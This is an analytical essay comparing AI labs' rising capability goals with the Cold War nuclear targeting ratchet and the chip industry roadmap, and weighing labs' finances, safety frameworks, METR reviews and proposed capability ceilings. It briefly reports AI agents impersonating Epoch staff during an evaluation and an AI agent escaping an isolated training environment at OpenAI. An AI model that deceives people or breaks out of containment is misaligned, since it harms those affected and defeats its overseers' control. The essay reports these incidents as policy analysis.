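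*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts mutual assured destruction, suggesting that each great power could deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, that same advantage would make a race to build it extremely dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that the contest with China is a race. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

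Belfield and Ruhl discuss an example closer to targeting requirements, the missile gap, which affected how many missiles the United States wanted. But they treat the gap as a mistake about Soviet forces and recommend better intelligence. That may not be enough if a ratchet is at work. McNamara knew that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the Air Force had claimed, and still felt unable to go below 1,000.

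In an essay that isn't about AI, Kaplan describes a review under President Obama in which General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces, told officials that a target needing two warheads for a 90% chance of destruction would need only one for a 75% chance. The same arithmetic can apply to AI agents. If a lab could recognize a successful attempt, it could use more computing power to run an agent several times on the same task and raise the chance of success. The success rate it required would then partly determine how much computing power it needed. OpenAI's definition of a research intern doesn't specify a success rate, so outsiders can't work out how much of OpenAI's demand for computing power comes from the standard it has set.

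### The chip industry's roadmap

The closest precedent for a capability roadmap may be a civilian one, the chip industry's. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. American chipmakers turned the trend into a shared plan in the early 1990s, when their trade association began publishing a roadmap. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade.

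The roadmap gave dates for each new generation of chips and listed the problems that engineers had to solve first. The industry needed common dates because a chipmaker could not produce smaller circuits until other companies had developed the necessary machines and materials. A supplier would lose its customers if it was two years late and have nobody to sell to if it was two years early.

But a chipmaker that only met the published date could expect its competitors to have the same chip, so it had a reason to aim for an earlier date. The 1994 roadmap gave 2001 as the expected date for circuits with features 180 nanometres wide, and the 1997 edition moved it up to 1999. No president or general had ordered companies to keep pace with Moore's forecast, but every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't, so Moore came to regard the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

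Forecasts of AI progress could become schedules in the same way. If labs expect the length of tasks AI can handle to keep doubling every few months, each may assume its rivals will keep that pace, and so buy enough computing power to match them. These purchases could then help make the forecast come true. This is still only a resemblance, since no lab has published a roadmap showing that it sets its goals this way.

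The chip industry also lowered some of its goals, but it did so because of physical limits and cost, not because customers had decided that their computers were fast enough. In the mid-2000s chipmakers stopped pursuing ever-higher clock speeds because the chips ran too hot. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, when only a handful of companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

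## The case that AI labs' goals do not ratchet in the same way

Chipmakers sold their chips to people who used them, so they soon learned whether a new design was worth having. The planners in Nebraska never got that kind of feedback, because nobody carried out the SIOP. They could assign 69 warheads to one anti-missile site near Moscow without finding out that its interceptors would not have stopped any of them. AI labs are much closer to the chipmakers in this respect, because more than a billion people use AI and those who pay for it can stop paying.

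### What customers can correct

OpenAI can't overrule its customers the way General Power could dismiss the Navy's criticisms of SIOP-62 and keep his plan. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

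Dissatisfied customers usually want a better model, though. A programmer who leaves OpenAI for Opus 5.5 gives OpenAI a reason to aim higher. Customers would give labs a reason to aim lower only if they decided that last year's models were good enough and bought the cheapest one that met their needs. So the market is good at correcting a lab that builds the wrong thing or charges too much, but much worse at correcting one that aims too high.

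Customers also don't bear most of the risk to other people. Suppose an AI agent is worth $100 to its buyer, costs $60 to run, and exposes strangers to $70 of expected damage. The buyer and the lab share a gain of $40, so the sale goes ahead, even though it leaves everyone as a group $30 worse off. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a small real case from October 2026, when AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation involving another organization, Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data, but Epoch could not have protected itself by cancelling a subscription.

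Customers also have no say over models they can't buy. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least six weeks before releasing it. If labs come to use their best models mainly for their own research, customers will judge a shrinking share of what labs build. User feedback weakens the comparison with nuclear planning, because a lab finds out fairly quickly if it has overestimated how useful its models are. But that feedback does much less to limit risks to outsiders, because a lab can ignore those risks and still satisfy its customers.

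### Who pays for the growth

A lab with disappointed customers can keep growing if investors and suppliers cover its losses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure is lower because it leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 explains in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

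| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 43% | 97% |

Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, but this difference can't explain most of the gap. Anthropic's customers paid for nearly everything it did that quarter, including its research, which is good evidence that demand supports its growth. Still, the $70.7 billion it owes for computing in the twelve months from October is slightly more than four quarters of revenue at that level, so it has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

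OpenAI depends much more on other people's confidence, and its spending plans have moved in both directions. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI cut its planned computing spending to about $600 billion in February 2026, it forecast about $280 billion of revenue for 2030. A July presentation put spending at $856 billion and 2030 revenue at $350 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The original commitments implied spending of about $900 billion over the same period, so OpenAI had almost reversed the cut within five months.

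This resembles the target lists that officials shortened and planners lengthened again. But OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast by a quarter, which would justify at least some of the 43% rise in spending. Stan adds that the July figure included infrastructure and the February one may not have, so part of the rise could come from a change in definition. OpenAI's next plan will be a better test, because if its goals follow demand, a year that ends 20% below expectations should lead it to plan for less computing power.

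Investors have already become more cautious. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion as AI stocks fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Voters can also be a check on labs' plans. After the American elections in November, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expected for 2027 because candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres had won (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*).

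These checks may work too slowly to affect the current roadmap. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the 2026 rate, it would use about $60 billion between now and March 2028, when its automated researcher is due. If the whole $130 billion is available, it could double that rate and still reach that date without new money. Investors are in roughly the same position as Congress was with SAC. They can refuse to pay, but they must rely on forecasts that the organization asking for the money helped to write.

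### Falling costs

Labs may also be raising their goals because the technology works and keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall in a year. They estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

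In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could get the same score for four hundredths of a cent a question. An organization whose tools become hundreds of times cheaper has good reason to attempt more with them. Customers also respond to lower prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to price cuts as well as to new models and agents.

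Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, objected that prices may be falling partly because AI companies sell at a loss. In the table above, OpenAI's costs were 2.35 times its revenue. If it charged full cost in January 2025 and now charges too little by that factor, the 725-fold price fall that Roodman and Bye calculate would shrink to about 310-fold. Subsidy is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, although OpenAI could be subsidizing one cheap model much more heavily than its business as a whole.

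*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running frontier models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as matching older levels of performance has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the labs' goals had stayed the same, their bills should have fallen sharply. Instead, they have spent the savings and much more on serving more people and building better models. Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research, so current demand directly explains only a small part of its spending.

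Falling costs can make a lab's ambitious goals reasonable, but they can also create commercial pressure to raise them. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If prices fall at the same rate, a task that earns a lab $100 million in its first quarter earns $34 million in the next and $12 million in the one after, unless customers use it more. A lab with long contracts for data centres then needs harder tasks to sell. SAC did not face this commercial pressure, because an old target did not become less valuable when a rival learned to hit it.

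### What more capability is for

Critics could accuse SIOP-62 of overkill because they could compare the planned destruction with a purpose, such as deterrence. A warhead beyond what that purpose needs adds only destruction. A more capable AI system might find a treatment or prove a theorem that its predecessor could not, so critics can't assume that the extra capability is waste. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, calls building such systems one of the best ways for humanity to expand "the frontiers of science and technology", though he also thinks it would be hubris or insanity to believe that doing so carries no risk.

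Overkill therefore has no clear equivalent in AI until someone says what the capability is for. A model that can summarize a long email correctly 99.9% of the time is about as capable as that job requires, but no model is close to being able to cure every disease. Labs have also built too little capability so far if the purpose is to do the work of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch tested six models on that work in November 2026, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

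This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and it seriously weakens any claim that labs already have more capability than they need. It doesn't show that labs would stop if they had more than they needed. The second test of a ratchet is whether a goal falls when the reason for it lapses, and a reason as broad as advancing science never lapses. Eisenhower at least had a sense of how much devastation was enough. A lab could make its goals testable by naming a task, a success rate and an acceptable cost, and treating any capability beyond those as surplus for that task.

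### More code, slightly more software

Labs and their customers can also mistake a measure of activity for the result they want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their output. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

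| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, and releases by only 30%. The authors' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which code C and human effort H matter equally, the standard formula is:

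output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (C) and human work (H) are both 1, output is 1. Raising C to 2.8 while H stays at 1 raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. These numbers are just an illustration, because the study's own model links several stages, but they show how a very large increase in activity can leave the final result nearly unchanged.

The study also followed four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where AI helps most, and it came out in May 2026, before the year's most capable models.

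A lab that judged its progress by lines of code would make the same kind of mistake as a planner who counted warheads. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays has the same weakness. But three economists could compare the code with the releases and publish the difference. Nobody could compare warhead counts with the results of a nuclear war, so a lasting error is less likely in AI than it was among the nuclear planners in Omaha.

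### Capability, power and harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, argue that people should think of AI like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and think people can limit that power without stopping progress in capability. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell summarizes the stages they describe: researchers invent a better language model, a company turns it into a tool for lawyers, and law firms then have to adopt it. Each stage takes time, and most recent progress has been in the first.

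On this view, a higher benchmark score has no immediate practical effect, whereas a warhead could destroy its target from the day it entered service. As an example of slow adoption, Narayanan notes that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day in 2025 (quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly). A later paper that he and his co-author helped write proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

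Progress in 2026 fits part of the argument. Models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath but still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. However, adoption has sped up, and near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The same newsletter links to data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, even though models had become much better at hacking. That is encouraging, but a few months without a rise is weak evidence about rare disasters, just as the absence of deaths from SIOP-62 did not show that the plan was safe.

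The argument is weakest inside the labs. Derek Thompson, a journalist who greatly admires the essay, asks what happens if the essay is wrong and AI that writes its own code starts to speed up its own development. Narayanan expects even that to follow the usual slow pattern. But a lab can use its own model without waiting for customers such as law firms to adopt it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled over the summer of 2026.

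Fast adoption would still matter little if people remained the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes 24 months without AI. If the output of finished research grew as much as commits did in the coding study, the project would take less than 9 months. If it grew only as much as releases did, the project would take more than 18 months.

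## Whether limits on AI capability hold when goals rise

A safety framework is a lab's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework treats faster AI research as a warning sign, and in November 2026 the company announced that it had met its threshold for this. A framework constrains a lab little while its models are far from the thresholds. If labs' goals rise and don't come back down, we would expect labs to loosen their limits as they or their rivals approach them. Otherwise, we would expect a lab to sometimes stop at a limit that it could have rewritten.

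### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

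In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes its threshold for automated research. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until it has done so equally well. But if a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Competitive pressure is probably strongest in that situation.

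OpenAI's 2025 revision has a similar exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of the protections in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

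The table lists the main changes since the start of 2025.

| Lab and date | Stricter | Looser | Dependent on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | | Use of the protections |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No longer has to define the next level's tests in advance | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | More attention to misaligned models used inside the company | Persuasion dropped as a tracked risk | Safeguards required |
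| Anthropic, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for manipulation; reviews of large internal uses | | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public safety goals | | Promise to hold back unsafe models |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Its oversight trust can demand outside review | | |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate framework for legal requirements | | |
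| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports | |

The count is ten changes towards strictness, five towards looseness and three towards dependence on rivals, though someone else might classify a few differently. The totals also make the labs look better than they should, because most of the stricter changes concern what a lab studies or discloses, while the three that depend on rivals affect whether it stops. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the greater attention to misalignment but criticizes OpenAI for rarely stating how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

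The timing of Anthropic's rewrite looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had addressed the most immediate risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later the company replaced the policy, roughly as one would expect from a ratchet. But Anthropic had already promised risk reports on its strongest models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published one that same day.

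*Responsible scaling policy v3*, by one of the people who first pitched responsible scaling policies in 2023, explains that the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since a company that lacked the safeguards could not train its next model. That pressure is much weaker if the company can change the policy instead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other labs will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

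A clearer test came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI restricted work on the model but released it to the public about a month later. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled Astra, but caused at most a short delay.

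### Twice the rate of progress

A model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly explained much of the increase.

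The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9-fold (3 × 3). Fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in methods.

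*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by an AI forecaster, takes this further. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so Cotra calculates, on simple assumptions, that improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner. She guesses that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and notes that staff informally report about twelvefold. If she is right, a lab could pass this threshold only after its way of working had changed enormously, so the threshold would give a late warning.

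METR spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. Its staff saw internal performance data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR's evidence for an acceleration is therefore much stronger than its evidence for any exact factor.

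METR also criticized how Anthropic had described the speed-up in its August risk report. The public version put it at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

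"Less than two" was a fair summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close the judgment was. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

Readers can't check METR's own estimate very far either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy is reasonable if a faster race is dangerous, but it also means that the more useful a lab's evidence of acceleration is, the less of it the public is likely to see.

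On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its findings three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in current models, and according to a document from the previous day, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

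Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of a forecast, without waiting for proof, which does not fit the ratchet argument well. It had revised the definition of the threshold in April and July, and the July version excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady. A company determined to avoid its own threshold could have used that definition to argue that the threshold had not been met.

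### What meeting the threshold changed

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. At that point, the company plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. Some of this was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. Labs can evidently set dated goals for safety as well as capability.

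Dario Amodei announced the larger steps in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models.

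Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Suppose researchers could finish a new model's successor in 90 days using the new model, but would work half as fast with the old one. During a 14-day wait, they would do seven days' worth of work at the new model's pace with the old model, and they would finish after 97 days in total. With a 60-day wait they would take 120 days, and with a 90-day wait 135.

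Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that runaway AI research might need six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total just 12 weeks. This is a strong objection to the waiting period as a safeguard, but the delay in pretraining matters more as evidence about ratchets, because Anthropic made it without any rule requiring it and while owing tens of billions of dollars for computing. Investors did not seem to mind the slowdown, perhaps because it was so small, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

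OpenAI had also paused for a while. In September an AI agent got out of an isolated training environment, so the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a lab can stop despite competition, but it was triggered by an accident rather than by a limit OpenAI had set in advance.

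### A ceiling measured in perplexity

Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on AI capability on 30 November, building on an essay that Pachocki had published eight days earlier. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

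Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability, p, to each word fragment that actually comes next. Researchers then calculate:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two points, the probability that the models typically gave the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. A seemingly small change in the score can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do, so a ceiling would have to be set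 precisely.

Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and it can keep falling gradually after a benchmark has saturated. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published several objections on 4 December. Each lab measures its loss on its own private code, so the numbers are not comparable. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which labs train a model by rewarding successful answers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan argues that if an agreement capped only pretraining, labs would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

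Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. Labs usually want high scores, but under a ceiling they would want their models to look weaker. For example, a lab could exclude the kind of code used in the test from its training data and get a worse score without making the model much less capable at other work.

A cap on pretraining has the same weakness as McNamara's ceiling on missiles, which did not limit warheads. The ceiling did hold for missiles, because he controlled the budget and Congress could count them. The perplexity proposal so far has no similar budget control or outside check. Each lab would calculate its own score, and nobody could refuse to pay for a model that went past the limit.

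Computing power would be easier to count, since data centres are large and chips come from a few companies. But in the example from Anthropic's policy, better methods triple each year what a unit of computing can do. A fixed cap would then allow nine times as much effective computing after two years. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year to prevent that growth.

### Inspectors, staff, chips and agreements

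The civilians who cut the nuclear target list in 1989–91 had the planners' manual and the defence secretary's authority, whereas METR had neither unrestricted access nor any power over Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require them. So far outside review has mainly changed what the public knows, above all by revealing how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two.

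Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, though Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to.

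Legal requirements may already have widened what OpenAI assesses. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason unconvincing. A year later OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. Its risk tiers include "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with persuasion.

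Staff have more influence over a lab than Burke or Shoup had over SIOP-62, because they can take their skills to a competitor. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and thinks this makes those companies adopt the practices. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs joined the calls for action that preceded the perplexity proposal. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction ("AISN #81", Center for AI Safety, September 2026). Amodei first called for slower progress that month. But the first reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so it is hard to attribute any particular limit to the resignation.

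Limits on chips have had a clearer effect on schedules, but they apply to the labs' foreign rivals. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to this computing power. In the United States, local opposition to data centres has led OpenAI to discuss revising its capacity for 2027. OpenAI discussing a revision is less than a cut, but lower capacity would limit every use of the hardware, including reinforcement learning.

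SALT I and START are the nuclear counterparts of an agreement between labs. The United States and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no agreed limit on AI capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

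Secrecy makes agreement harder even between American labs. Suppose two labs each promise to wait if they have strong evidence that the other is being careful. Both are careful, but each hides the evidence of this to avoid helping its rival. Neither promise takes effect, so both labs go ahead. Embedded evaluators could fix this by confirming that a lab's safeguards work without revealing how it trains its models.

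### What to watch for

Several events in 2027 could help to show whether these limits hold.

| Event | Evidence for a ratchet | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, due in January | It starts on time although safeguards are not ready | Anthropic delays it again until they are |
| The 14-day wait | Anthropic drops it when a rival releases a better model | Anthropic lengthens it before any law requires it to |
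| The first perplexity limit | OpenAI raises it as its models get close, without better safeguards | OpenAI publishes a number in advance and stops there |
| Slower progress in China | American labs keep the same goals and find another reason for them | They postpone a goal or buy less computing power |
| Anthropic's research threshold | A new definition means that the company no longer meets it | The definition stays and the safeguards get stricter |

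To interpret any of these, outsiders would need to know the labs' reasons. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, for example, its safeguards may be ready. The company could make that easier to judge by publishing in advance what it must finish before the run begins.
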